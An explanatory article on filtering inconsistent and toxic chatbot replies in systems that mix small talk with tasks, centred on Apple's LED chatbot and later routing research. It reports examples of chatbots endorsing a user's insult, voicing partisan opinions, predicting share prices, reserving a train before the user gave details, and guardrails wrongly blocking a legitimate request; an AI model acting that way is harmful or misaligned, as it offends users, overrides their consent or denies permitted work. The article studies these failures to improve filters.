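# Filtering inconsistent and toxic replies in chatbots that also carry out tasks

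## What the system does and what can go wrong

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language, by text or voice. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, distinguish task-oriented systems, which converse with users to complete a fixed task such as finding a restaurant, from chatbots, which imitate the longer, looser conversations people have with each other. They add that modern systems mix the two. For example, a booking site's assistant may well chat about the weather, reserve a table, and then chat again.

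A chatbot that also carries out tasks can give bad replies both in casual conversation and during a task. It may contradict what it told the user a minute ago, give a wrong price, or agree with an insult. One remedy is an *output filter*, which checks a drafted reply before the user receives it. In *Low-Resource Adaptation of Open-Domain Generative Chatbots*, Gerhard-Young, Anantha and colleagues (2021) built such a filter into LED, a small chatbot developed at Apple, to remove "inconsistent and potentially toxic responses".

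### A conversation with a restaurant assistant

Suppose that a user, Maya, opens a booking service's chat on a Friday afternoon. She writes that it has rained all day and asks whether the assistant minds. The assistant replies that it is a program and has never eaten anything, but that this sounds like an evening for soup. Maya then asks for a cheap Spanish restaurant in the north of the city, for two people at seven. The assistant searches the service's database and proposes Casa Olmo. Maya accepts, and the assistant books the table. When she asks how late she can cancel, the assistant replies that she can do so free of charge until five o'clock, because the operator requires two hours' notice. Maya then returns to small talk, complaining that the waiter at the last place was slow and that all waiters are idiots. The assistant answers that a slow dinner is annoying and that a full dining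 room on a Friday is hard work.

Maya's remarks about the rain and the waiters are *chit-chat*, conversation with no goal beyond talking. Everything in between, from the request for a restaurant to the question about cancelling, is *task-oriented dialogue*, which is meant to get something done and usually relies on a database or other software.

To book a table, the assistant has to fill in a set of *slots*, like the boxes on a paper form. Maya's wishes give the slots their values: food = Spanish, area = north, price = cheap, people = 2, time = 19:00. The *dialogue state* is the assistant's record of what the user has asked for so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, stress that the state covers more than the latest message. In their example, a user asks for a cheaper restaurant, then for Thai food downtown, then where the place is. After the third message,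 the state still holds the price, food and area, along with the request for the address. Likewise, Maya's outburst about waiters doesn't change her slots. If she next writes "make it half past seven", only the time changes.

The assistant may draft several answers, called *candidate replies*, for each turn and pick among them. In response to the complaint about waiters, one candidate might sympathise over the slow dinner while another agrees that waiters are idiots. The output filter should block the insult before Maya sees it.

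### Two ways to build it

The older design divides the work among four modules. Natural language understanding turns Maya's sentence into a topic (restaurants), an intention (find a table) and a set of slot values. State tracking merges those values with what she said before. A dialogue policy picks the next step, such as asking for a missing value, querying the database, confirming or recommending. Generation puts that step into words. It often starts from a *delexicalised reply*, a sentence with placeholders such as "[name] serves [food] food", which the program then fills from the database. Jurafsky and Martin trace the slot-filling approach to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program, and describe it as the dominant one in industry for over thirty years.

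It appealed to developers because it gave them control. They could inspect each step and attach business rules to each intention, as *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) notes. Its weakness, which *Spec-TOD* (2025) also describes, is that a mistake in an early module carries over to the later ones. If the understanding module mistakes "seven" for the number of guests, the tracker stores people = 7, the policy searches for a large table, and the generator writes a polite reply about the wrong booking.

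In the current design, one large language model does most of this. It chats, and when it needs something from outside, it outputs a *tool call*, a structured request that other software carries out. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the setup shared by recent tests of such assistants: a conversation, a set of tools, a database that the tools read or change, and a document of rules for the assistant. That document is also called a "policy", which is easily confused with the policy module of the older design, so "the operator's rules" is a safer term.

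Ferro and Lopez de Lacalle (2026) built a shopping assistant of this kind in *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning*. Given Maya's request, a model using the same loop would write a short note on what it needs (a cheap Spanish place in the north), output a search call, receive the matching records, and repeat the cycle until it could write an answer. They graded 100 replies per product domain by hand, without knowing which system had produced them. For questions about clothes, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 50% of the time with all the product data in its prompt and 60% with tools. A much smaller model, which they trained on successful runs, reached 67%. For furniture, where scenes held fewer objects, the figures were 77%, 80% and 82%. Stronger models exist now, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best current assistants, but the experiment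 does show that a model can have access to the right record and still write a reply that conflicts with it.

The two designs overlap. *clem:todd* (2025) compares a single model with versions in which language models fill the separate modules and the software validates each output before passing it on. The choice of design determines what a filter can inspect. It can check the slot values and the chosen next step in a modular system, but with a single model it has only the transcript, the tool calls with their results, and the text of the reply. A single model may also have no separate component that decides between chat and task, since that decision is part of how the model behaves.

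### Sorting faults by what the reply conflicts with

The same sentence can be fine in one conversation and wrong in another, so it helps to ask what a reply conflicts with. Maya's conversation includes an example of each kind of conflict.

| The reply conflicts with | What holds in Maya's conversation | A faulty reply |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's earlier words | It is a program and has never eaten anything | "I had the soup at Casa Olmo last week." |
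| The user's words | Maya wants a table for two | "And how many of you are there?" |
| The database | Casa Olmo is cheap | "Casa Olmo is rather expensive." |
| The operator's rules | Free cancellation ends at five | "You can cancel free of charge until seven." |
| Norms of decency | Maya has called waiters idiots | "They really are." |

The soup example is a *self-contradiction*, a conflict with something the system said earlier in the same conversation. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), which presents a method for judging chatbots turn by turn, labels this fault separately from "partner contradiction", in which a reply contradicts or misremembers what the user said. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) explicitly counts asking again for something the user has already answered as a partner contradiction, so the question about the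 number of guests qualifies. A difference of opinion, such as the assistant preferring sunshine when Maya prefers rain, does not.

*Record inconsistency* covers conflicts with the database, the dialogue state or the operator's rules. These errors are easy to miss because the rest of the sentence can be flawless. Ferro and Lopez de Lacalle point out that a reply that gives a price of $30 instead of $300 would still do well on a score based on word overlap. The dialogue state can also be wrong, since it is only the system's record of what the user said. If the tracker has wrongly stored seven guests, a reply about a table for seven agrees with the state but conflicts with what Maya said.

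Researchers classify inconsistencies differently. *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (Labruna and Magnini, 2024) distinguishes internal consistency, between the turns of a dialogue, from external consistency, between the dialogue and the database. *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses three labels, for conflicts with the user's current request, with the earlier dialogue and with the database. The earlier dialogue includes both the user's and the system's turns, so the second label covers the system's self-contradictions as well as some of its mistakes about the user.

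A single reply can also have several faults. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, a user wants a route to a petrol station called Valero that avoids traffic, and the system offers a route to Willows Market with heavy traffic. The reply gives the wrong destination, contradicts the earlier turns, and reports heavy traffic when the database lists no traffic at Willows Market. Across their collection, 64.8% of replies are inconsistent, and the three labels apply to 48.5%, 21.4% and 52.1% of replies, so the average inconsistent reply has nearly two labels.

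*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists broken policies among the typical failures of customer-service assistants, along with wrong information and incomplete transactions. Some of these failures are actions, which a filter that checks only the reply can miss. For example, an assistant may break a policy by booking before Maya has agreed, then send her an accurate confirmation. The filter would find nothing wrong with that message.

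In *Recent Advances towards Safe, Responsible, and Moral Dialogue Systems*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe toxic content as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content that makes users uncomfortable and drives them away. Finch and colleagues call replies "antisocial" if they are insulting, hateful or excessively vulgar. The reply "They really are" contains no rude word and is offensive only as an answer to Maya. Deng and colleagues give a similar case, in which a user applauds violence and the bot agrees. A *toxic reply* is therefore one that insults or demeans someone, or endorses an offensive statement.

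### Measuring a filter

Many checks for contradiction use *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, "I have never eaten anything" entails "I have never eaten soup", contradicts "I had the soup last week", and is neutral towards "Casa Olmo is in the north". A contradiction detector compares a candidate reply with the earlier turns in this way.

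The detector usually outputs a score, such as one between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a *threshold* at which the filter flags the reply. (Other parts of these systems use thresholds too. Gerhard-Young and colleagues chose 0.8 for the LED component that separates factual questions from chat.) Suppose a filter checks 100 replies, of which 10 are bad. It flags 12, and 9 of those are bad. *Precision* is the share of flagged replies that are bad, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of bad replies that the filter flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. If the developer raises the threshold until the filter flags only 5 replies, all of them bad, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%.

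*F1* packs both numbers into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.82 at the lower threshold and 0.67 at the higher one. Because F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, a filter cannot get a good score by flagging everything. But the score doesn't show which of the two is low. Gerhard-Young and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94 for LED's question classifier and 0.61 for its check on inconsistent and toxic replies. A score of 0.61 could come from either of two filters that an operator would tell apart within a day: one that catches 78% of bad replies but is wrong in half of its flags, or one that misses half of the bad replies but is right in 78% of its flags.

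Interpreting any of this requires the *base rate*, which is how common bad replies are before any filtering. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used an automated grader on the replies that ChatGPT users received from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. The grader counted 63.4 cases of harassment, 39.0 of hate and 322.3 of fabricated facts per 100,000 assistant turns. These figures give a sense of scale, but ChatGPT is a general assistant, and a restaurant bot could do better or worse.

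If a filter catches 75% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, then at the harassment rate given earlier it would catch about 48 of the 63 harassing replies in every 100,000. It would also flag about 1,000 innocent replies, so its precision would be below 5%. On a test set of 1,000 replies, half of them bad, the same filter would catch 375 with 5 false alarms, for a precision of 99%, though its recall would still be 75%. Test sets tend to contain a high proportion of bad examples. The 64.8% in Qin and colleagues' collection is so high because they created contradictions on purpose, by swapping database values automatically and paying annotators to rewrite replies. Precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to the number of false alarms in a live service.

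### Why chat and task need different checks

In chat, there is rarely a record to check a reply against. No database holds the right answer to whether the assistant minds the rain, for example, so the filter can only compare the reply with earlier turns and a standard of decency. Chat replies can also offend in any number of ways, because users can raise any subject and even agreeing with them can be an insult. Bookings are narrower in scope, and the filter can check a claim such as "Casa Olmo is cheap" against the database.

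False alarms also do more harm during a task. If the filter blocks a harmless joke about rain, Maya gets a duller answer and probably never notices. If it blocks the sentence that confirms her table, the booking may already be in the database while she thinks it failed and reserves somewhere else. A crude list of forbidden words could cause the same problem by blocking the confirmation of an order for a Bloody Mary. Each such block lowers *task success*, the share of dialogues in which the system gave the user everything requested, even though no reply was false or rude.

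An operator might therefore want the toxicity check to flag replies more readily in chat than during a booking. The system would then need to know which kind of message the assistant is answering, and Maya's next message may be both kinds, joking about the weather and asking to make the booking for half past seven.

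## The LED chatbot: one pipeline from question to filtered reply

The LED chatbot makes this kind of decision about every question, and it also filters its drafted answers. LED, short for Lightweight Entertainment Domain, talks about films and music. Gerhard-Young and colleagues wanted it to run on a phone, because a round trip to a server takes time and a phone may have no connection. The leading open-domain chatbots of 2021 were far too large for a phone, with billions of *parameters*, the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training. The team chained together several small models, each with its own job, that had 276 million parameters in total.

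### From question to draft

If a user asks when the song "Skyfall" came out and then writes, "Who is the artist?", the first module, for *reference resolution*, uses the earlier turns to rewrite the second question as "Who is the artist of the song Skyfall?" The word "song" matters because there is also a film called Skyfall, and if the module chose the film, every later module would work on the wrong question. LED has no slots, so it relies on this rewriting where a booking system would use a dialogue state.

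The rewritten question goes to the *factual classifier*, which separates questions that need outside knowledge from opinion questions and small talk. A question counts as factual only if it scores above 0.8, so borderline questions stay with the chat model on the phone. This fits the aim of contacting a server as rarely as possible.

The question about the artist is factual, so it goes to a module called ExtractNParaphrase. BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, fetches a handful of passages. A small reading model marks the words that answer the question, and LED combines the search score with the reader's score to pick the best answer. A paraphraser then turns the name into a sentence, "Skyfall is by Adele."

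If the user had asked "Do you like it?", the question would have gone to the reply generator instead. The team built the generator from the smallest version of Blender, a Facebook chatbot. They left the half of the network that processes the input unchanged and trained the half that generates the reply on four public conversation datasets and 100,000 turns of their own about films. The generator can't look up documents, so when the classifier sends it a factual question by mistake, it can answer only from what it retained in training. The final filter would catch a made-up fact only if it clashed with something earlier in the conversation.

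| Module | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Reference resolution | 90 million |
| Factual classifier | 11 million |
| Reply generator | 90 million |
| Passage retrieval and answer extraction | 50 million |
| Paraphraser | 24 million |
| Inconsistency/toxicity predictor | about 11 million (inferred) |
| Total | 276 million |

Gerhard-Young and colleagues don't give the size of the predictor, which filters the output. The other modules add up to 265 million parameters, which leaves 11 million of the system's total for the predictor. That is plausible because the factual classifier is the same size and both are versions of ALBERT, a compact language model.

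### One classifier for two faults

The predictor reads a drafted reply and the conversation so far, then judges whether the reply is acceptable. The team trained it on DECODE, a public collection of dialogues that contain contradictions, and on their own film dataset, for which crowd workers wrote 10,000 conversations of ten turns each. The workers had to keep to a neutral persona, and the team checked the replies against guidelines that banned profanity and controversy and limited each reply to 30 words.

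As the team describes them, neither DECODE nor the film conversations supply toxic replies. DECODE marks contradictions, and the guidelines kept rudeness out of the film conversations. A classifier normally needs examples of both toxic and non-toxic replies. The film replies may have served as the non-toxic examples, though the paper doesn't explain how the team labelled them for this purpose. Even then, the predictor would have learned what polite talk about films looks like but very little about insults.

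This may partly explain the predictor's F1 of 0.61, against 0.94 for the factual classifier. The predictor's task is also harder, because detecting a contradiction requires comparing the reply with the right earlier turn, while a question's wording is usually enough to tell whether it asks for a fact.

The F1 score of 0.61 combines contradictions and toxic replies, so it doesn't measure how well the filter catches each. For example, if a test set has 90 contradictions and 10 toxic replies, and a filter flags 100 replies of which 61 are bad, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.61. Those 61 could all be contradictions, with every toxic reply reaching the user, or they could be 51 contradictions and all 10 toxic replies.

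A combined classifier with one score has only one threshold, so the operator can't make it stricter about insults without also making it stricter about contradictions and raising false alarms for both. Using one classifier instead of two saves only 11 million parameters, or 4% of LED's total, plus the time to run a second ALBERT of the same size. That time may have mattered on a phone in 2021, but Gerhard-Young and colleagues don't report a comparison.

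### What the human ratings measure

Human raters gave the whole LED chatbot a score of 86.17. The largest Blender model in the comparison, which has 2.7 billion parameters and is ten times the size of LED, scored 86.56.

The score is the *sensibleness and specificity average* (SSA), which *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) introduced as the simple average of two ratings. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) defines a reply as sensible if it makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. A reply is specific if it relates to the particular context. Specificity is included because a bot that gives only bland answers can still score well on sensibleness.

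| System | Parameters | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender, small | 90 million | 72.60 | 83.10 | 77.85 |
| LED without reference resolution | 186 million | 78.28 | 89.12 | 83.70 |
| LED | 276 million | 80.38 | 91.95 | 86.17 |
| Blender, large | 2.7 billion | 80.42 | 92.70 | 86.56 |

If these are percentages of replies, about one LED reply in five wasn't sensible. Some of those were presumably contradictions, but the rating doesn't separate contradictions from other kinds of nonsense. More replies were specific than sensible, so at least 11% of replies fitted the topic but made no sense or contradicted an earlier turn.

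The SSA hardly accounts for toxicity. A rater could mark "They really are", the insulting answer to Maya's complaint about waiters, as both sensible and specific. A filter that replaced it with a bland reply might even lower the SSA.

The team collected these ratings only on their own film data, because they had few annotators, and they report no margin of error. "Comparable" is a fair word for the result, but these numbers don't show which of the top two systems is better. The table does show that reference resolution adds about 2.5 points. It has no matching row for LED without the predictor, so the filter's contribution to the score is unknown. The team's automatic measure, *perplexity*, can't show that contribution either, because it measures how well the generator predicts human-written replies, which doesn't involve the filter.

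### Three bad replies

Gerhard-Young and colleagues give examples of three kinds of reply they were unhappy with and hope a better predictor will deal with them. A classifier trained on contradictions would do poorly on all three.

In one exchange, a user asks about three basketball teams, the Warriors, the Lakers and the Raptors, and LED says it likes each one. The LED team attributes this to Empathetic Dialogues, a training collection in which one speaker plays a sympathetic listener. Liking all three teams is not a contradiction, so a detector would have an inconsistency to find only if the user repeatedly asked for LED's favourite and got a different name each time. Constant agreement is mostly just dull, unless the user says something toxic. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treats agreement with a toxic message as a separate kind of unsafe reply.

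In another exchange, a user asks for LED's opinion on Israel, and LED replies that it is "not a fan". The team counts this as a failure of the predictor. They say the predictor made such partisan answers much rarer, but they give no before-and-after counts. Contradiction training would not help here because the printed exchange has no earlier turn for the answer to contradict. The neutral tone of the film data might have helped a little, if it carried over from films to countries. Sun and colleagues also have a category for this fault, in which a bot continues a sensitive topic and expresses a view. They left it out of their dataset of 11,000 labelled exchanges because people in different regions and cultures disagree about which topics are sensitive. An operator that wants neutrality probably has to list the subjects on which its bot should offer no opinion.

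In the last example, a user asks whether it is time to sell all their Tesla stock, and LED replies confidently that the price will go up soon. The team blames Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset that trains a model to display expert knowledge. The reply is polite and contradicts nothing, but an entertainment bot should not predict share prices. Sun and colleagues call the general fault "unauthorized expertise" and concentrate on medicine. To help label their data, they trained a classifier to spot medical advice, and its labels agreed with human judgements more than 92% of the time on a sample of 200. A similar detector for financial advice looks feasible, but someone would have to build it. A stricter router could also have kept the question away from the chat model.

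### Flagged replies and missing tasks

The paper doesn't describe what LED does with a reply that the predictor flags. LED might draft another, fall back on a canned reply, or send nothing. The choice matters a good deal because the predictor's F1 is as low as 0.61.

Gerhard-Young and colleagues also write that LED "seamlessly transitions between chatting and performing transactional tasks", but their experiments don't test this. The factual classifier separates questions with a looked-up answer from questions of opinion, and looking up who sang "Skyfall" is not a transaction. None of the modules makes a booking or changes a record, so if Maya asked LED to book a table, neither route would fit. The nearest one would search for passages about restaurants and paraphrase what it found. The team discusses real transactions, such as playing a film, only under future work, where they sensibly suggest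 that a system could learn from users stopping a film when it is the wrong one.

LED is an example of a filter attached to a chatbot that also answers factual questions, but it provides no evidence about how such a filter behaves during a booking.

### The same functions on later devices

LED is now a historical design, and phones hold much larger models. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the device. Apple compressed most of the parameters to 2 bits each, so the model takes up roughly 750 megabytes. LED's 276 million parameters would take about 550 megabytes at 16 bits each, so Apple's model fits about eleven times as many parameters into roughly a third more space. In 2026 Apple added a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices. This model stays in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion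 parameters at a time.

Apple's recent systems still separate conversation from facts. Apple's 2025 report warns that the 3-billion-parameter model is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". Apple's talk for app developers, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), shows the model describing a plain bagel as covered in toppings and advises developers to put verified information into the prompt. Siri AI, an assistant Apple (2026) announced in June, gets current facts from the web. The Decoder reports that Apple uses its own "World Knowledge Service" for this, a role roughly like that of ExtractNParaphrase in LED.

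LED couldn't carry out tasks, which chatbots now do through tool calls. Apple's software forces each call into a format that the app developer has defined, so the model can't invent a tool name. A correctly formatted call can still contain wrong values, such as a booking for seven people when the user asked for two. Amazon says of its Alexa+ assistant that the unpredictability of language models can be acceptable in chat but not when the assistant controls devices in the home. Alexa+ chooses a model for each request, and Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) shows how an app can change the model, tools and instructions partway through a conversation while keeping its history.

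The filter has changed most. Apple now trains separate guardrail models, and its framework checks both the main model's input and its output. Its list of sensitive content has 6 categories and 58 subcategories, including slurs and "Controversial and Sensitive Topics", which would cover LED's answer about Israel. Google also filters both the prompt and the result for Gemini Nano, its model for Android phones, and gives safety training to the model and its adaptations to particular apps (Zhang and Couque, *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, 2024). Daniel Rausch, who heads Alexa at Amazon, told Automated that the assistant uses more than 70 models and that a number of its components enforce guardrails (*Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era*, 2026).

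These companies describe their filters as targeting harmful content. None mentions a module that compares a drafted reply with the assistant's earlier statements, which was the part of LED's predictor with the clearest training data. Consistency now seems to be left to the main model, with help from the conversation history and facts from tools. That is reasonable with stronger models, but it leaves no second check when the main model contradicts itself.

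False alarms are also still a problem. Zhang and Couque write that Google's filters work "without any loss in quality", but they give no figures. Apple adjusted its guardrails in 2026 to reduce false positives and promised further improvements in iOS 27. A developer testing a beta of that release reported a false positive in a forum post, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. The developer's app answers questions about snooker players from a verified database, and the guardrail blocked "Tell me about Judd Trump", a request about a professional player. A more permissive setting let the app answer in plain text, but the request still failed for structured output, which the setting didn't cover and the app needed to display a player card.

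## Telling chat from tasks, and switching between them

LED's factual classifier separates questions that need a looked-up answer from everything else. A booking assistant instead has to separate messages that ask it to do something from those that only keep the conversation going. The *router* makes this decision. In some systems it is a separate classifier that reads each message first, and in others it is part of how a single model behaves.

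The router's decision also determines which checks the reply gets. Replies to requests get a record check, which compares them with the database, the dialogue state and the operator's rules, but replies to small talk usually don't.

### A classifier that reads the message first

*A Trustworthy, Responsible and Interpretable System to Handle Chit Chat* (Agrawal, Suri and Menon, 2019) describes a separate router built at Microsoft from messages people had sent to a personal assistant. Four judges labelled each message as chat, task, information or junk, and a message counted as chat if at least three judges chose that label. About 19% of the messages counted as chat, 75% served as counterexamples, and the team left out the rest.

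The team then added examples from the assistant's logs. They used common requests about weather, finance and maps as counterexamples. They labeled messages that had triggered a web search as chat if users ignored the results and soon tried again, since those users had probably wanted a conversation. This gave about 30,000 chat messages and 300,000 others.

One part of the classifier scores the words and short letter sequences in a message, another scores its overall meaning, and a small decision tree combines the two scores. The classifier had a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 80.2%, so nearly all the messages it labelled as chat were chat, but it missed about a fifth of the chat. Developers can correct the word-based part by hand. If the classifier keeps labelling questions like "Is it raining in Leeds?" as chat, they can give that phrase a negative weight.

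Identifying the intent of a chat message proved harder. The four judges reached a consensus only 77% of the time. For example, "What do you think about love?" could be a request for the bot's opinion or an opening to talk about love. Agrawal and colleagues therefore defined 79 specific intents with direct answers, such as a request for a joke, and 20 generic ones with evasive answers. A specific intent required a very close match, because a scripted answer to "Do you like ice-cream?" may not suit a question about ice-cream that isn't frozen. Specific intents covered only a quarter of the distinct messages but more than half of the traffic.

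The Microsoft router also does some filtering before the bot produces a reply. Its intent classifier uses the output of an offensive-text detector, and the system flags whether a generative model can safely answer. If the user is probably criticising the bot, the flag switches generation off. The team gives the example of a user who asks whether the bot thinks Hitler was cool, and a generative model that answers yes. On a test of 5,000 messages, the system without generation had a precision of 84% and a recall of 75%. Generation needed a lot of supervision and brought only a modest gain, raising recall to 79% but lowering precision to 82%.

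### Two ways to misroute a message

Suppose that Maya has a table booked for seven o'clock and writes, "What a downpour, half past seven would be kinder to our shoes." The router classifies the message as chat because of the rain and the joke. The chat model replies, "Half past seven it is, stay dry!" but sends no request to the booking software, so the database still lists 19:00. The reply is polite, and a contradiction detector may well treat the new time as an agreed change. Comparing the reply with the booking record would have caught the mismatch, but the system doesn't run that check on chat. Maya arrives half an hour late for a table that the restaurant may have given away.

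The opposite mistake can happen while the assistant is still searching. Maya writes, "My sister would eat Korean food every night if you let her." She is only chatting, but the router treats the message as a request, and the state tracker replaces food = Spanish with food = Korean. The assistant then proposes a cheap Korean restaurant in the north of the city. This time a record check runs, but the reply passes because the restaurant exists and matches the dialogue state. Catching the error would require comparing the reply with Maya's own words.

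The two mistakes therefore need different remedies. For the first, the system can use the reply as well as the user's message to decide whether to check the records. If a reply mentions a time, a price or a booking, the filter can check it against the records whatever the router decided. That wouldn't help with the Korean restaurant, because the record itself is wrong. In that case, the assistant could ask Maya whether she wants to change the cuisine before it overwrites anything.

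### One model trained on both modes

A single model can learn chat and tasks together if both kinds of training example have the same format. In *UniDS*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2021) started with DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, and trained it further on equal numbers of Reddit dialogues and dialogues from MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of conversations about services such as hotels, restaurants and trains. For every message, the model writes a state, receives a database result, chooses a next step and writes the reply.

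| Step | A chat message | A task message |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | "does money buy happiness?" | "i am looking for a cheap hotel." |
| State | chat: money, happiness | hotel: price = cheap |
| Database result | no matches | matches found |
| Next step | chat | ask for the area |
| Reply | An answer that it depends on the spending | A question about which part of town the user prefers |

The label at the front of the state, "chat" or "hotel", serves as the router. A filter can use the same label to choose its checks.

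UniDS also copies the nouns from a chat message into the state. Unlike in the Korean food mistake, these nouns aren't search criteria, because they sit under the chat label and have no values. Copying them also helps with tasks, and the smaller of two UniDS models completed 77.0% of tasks with the nouns and 72.8% without them. Zhao and colleagues think that copying nouns from chat teaches the model to copy users' wishes from their requests.

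To test switching, the team put two turns of one kind of dialogue before a dialogue of the other kind. Their measure, Switch-*n*, is the share of cases in which the model changes its type of reply within *n* turns after the switch.

| Direction | Model | Switch-1 | Switch-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat to task | 12 layers | 65.8% | 99.5% |
| Chat to task | 24 layers | 64.4% | 99.2% |
| Task to chat | 12 layers | 31.8% | 98.9% |
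| Task to chat | 24 layers | 37.0% | 96.6% |

Zhao and colleagues sum this up as a successful switch within two turns in almost 98% of cases, but the first turn matters more for a filter. When the user moved from chat to a task, about a third of the first replies were still chat, so a filter that relied on the model's label would have skipped the record check on them. In the other direction, about two thirds of the first replies were still in task mode. In the team's example of a slow switch, which is harmless, the user arranges a taxi and then asks how the assistant's New Year's resolution is going, and the assistant answers that all is well and thanks the user "for inquiring with us". The test was rather harsh, because the two halves of each conversation were unrelated.

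Unrelated remarks in the middle of a booking did more damage. The team inserted one into each task dialogue and measured a combined score for task completion and wording. UniDS lost between 3 and 4 points out of roughly 100, and a comparison model trained only on tasks lost between 5.4 and 6.2. With two remarks, UniDS lost more than 8 points and the task-only model lost about 11. In one example, the task-only model responded to an irrelevant remark by reserving a train at random, before the user had given all the details. UniDS gave a chatty answer, left the state unchanged, and continued the task when the user returned to it. The random reservation is a worse version of the second routing mistake because it led to an action, not just a wrong search.

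### When the assistant changes the subject

In these tests the user always starts the switch, but an assistant can also start one, for instance by offering to find a restaurant when the user has been talking about food. Liu, Ultes and colleagues (2023) trained models to do this in *Unified Conversational Models with System-Initiated Transitions between Chit-Chat and Task-Oriented Dialogues*. They used FusedChat, a version of MultiWOZ in which people wrote small talk before or after each task. When the chat comes first, it has to contain a detail, such as the type of food, that the user repeats in the first request. The model can learn from this link, which the spliced dialogues in the UniDS test lacked.

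In most FusedChat conversations, the user makes the switch, so Liu and colleagues had two students write transition sentences for 592 of them. The researchers then put two markers in front of the model's input. One indicates whether the reply should be chat or task, and the other whether it should include a transition. The model produced a transition at 98.98% of the turns that called for one when given the correct markers, 56.95% when classifiers predicted the markers from the conversation, and 3.05% without markers.

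Timing the transitions was evidently the difficulty. The classifier for chat or task was right 98.89% of the time. The one for transitions scored 92.05%, but a classifier that never predicted a transition would score about 89%, because FusedChat dialogues average about nine system replies with only one transition among them. The 98.98% figure also measures only whether the model produced a transition, and Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the sentences.

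A reply that moves from chat to an offer of help is a mixed case for an output filter. In one example, a user is looking forward to trying Indian food for the first time, and the model wishes them fun and then offers to help with "the booking of the Indian restaurant". The offer refers to a particular restaurant, although nobody has searched for one yet.

### What has to survive the switch

Suppose Maya mentions, while chatting about her week, that the friend she is meeting is vegetarian, and ten minutes later she asks for a restaurant. If the assistant starts the task with an empty state, it may recommend a steakhouse, and checking the reply against the database and the state will not catch the mistake.

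In a follow-up, *System-Initiated Transitions from Chit-Chat to Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2023), Liu and colleagues built a component that looks for such details. It reads the chat and outputs a service, a slot and a value. In one example, it gets "restaurant", "food" and "Korean restaurant" from casual talk. In another, a user chats about visiting London Kings Cross, and the system offers to look for a train there. The component can also output "unknown", meaning the conversation gives no reason to switch yet.

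An assistant can sensibly respond to a remark like this with an offer, because the user can turn it down. If Maya's assistant asked, "Would you like me to look for Korean food instead?", she could say no, and the state would stay correct.

The component's main limitation is its fixed list of slots. It recognizes four services and six slots (day, destination, departure, food, name and type). "Vegetarian" might fit under food, but a nut allergy would not. A current language model can use the whole conversation, so it doesn't need a slot to keep track of the allergy. It still has to pass the allergy to the search tool, and if the tool has no field for it, the model has to check the results itself.

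Older models often lost such details because they used so little of the conversation. The basic model in Liu and colleagues' first study used only the user's latest message, and the versions with transitions used up to three turns. UniDS used all earlier turns and their states, up to 1,024 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). It cut the oldest text first, so small talk from before the booking would be removed before anything later.

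The filter needs the same history. If the assistant said in chat that it has never eaten anything, the filter needs that sentence during the booking to catch a later draft that praises the soup from personal experience. The assistant also has to keep track of unfinished steps. If it has asked Maya to confirm a table and she replies with a joke, it should still be waiting for her answer.

### Getting back to the task

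FusedChat allows only one switch per conversation, so a model trained on it gets no examples of people returning to what they were doing. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (Yoon, Son and colleagues, 2025) introduces TACT, a dataset built to fill this gap. One version extends MultiWOZ and contains 7,199 dialogues, and another extends SLURP, a collection of requests to a home assistant, and contains 9,936.

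The dialogues follow two main patterns, though longer ones also occur. For task–chat–task, the team took at least four turns of a task dialogue and inserted small talk at a natural break between two of the user's goals. For chat–task–chat, they added small talk before and after a short task of two or three turns. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored each dialogue on whether it conveyed the user's intent correctly, switched sensibly between chat and task, and read naturally.

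Yoon and colleagues count *switches*, in which the assistant moves from one mode to the other, and *recoveries*, in which it returns to the mode it left. Each counts as an attempt when the assistant proposes it and as a success when the user accepts it. The table gives the average counts per dialogue on the MultiWOZ version and the share of dialogues in which the model got every mode and every task intent right.

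| Model | Whole dialogue right | Switches: attempted / successful | Recoveries: attempted / successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B trained on FusedChat | 33.24% | 0 / 0 | none |
| GPT-4o with four examples | 36.76% | 1.577 / 0.865 | 1.571 / 0.652 |
| Llama 8B trained on TACT | 75.59% | 1.322 / 1.300 | 0.977 / 0.856 |
| The same, with preference training | 75.74% | 1.343 / 1.322 | 0.977 / 0.859 |

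Preference training, in the last row, shows the model pairs of replies and adjusts it towards the better one in each pair. It hardly changed the routing, but human judges preferred this model to GPT-4o about 70% of the time across 77 dialogues. An automatic judge, which could also declare a tie, preferred it 41% of the time.

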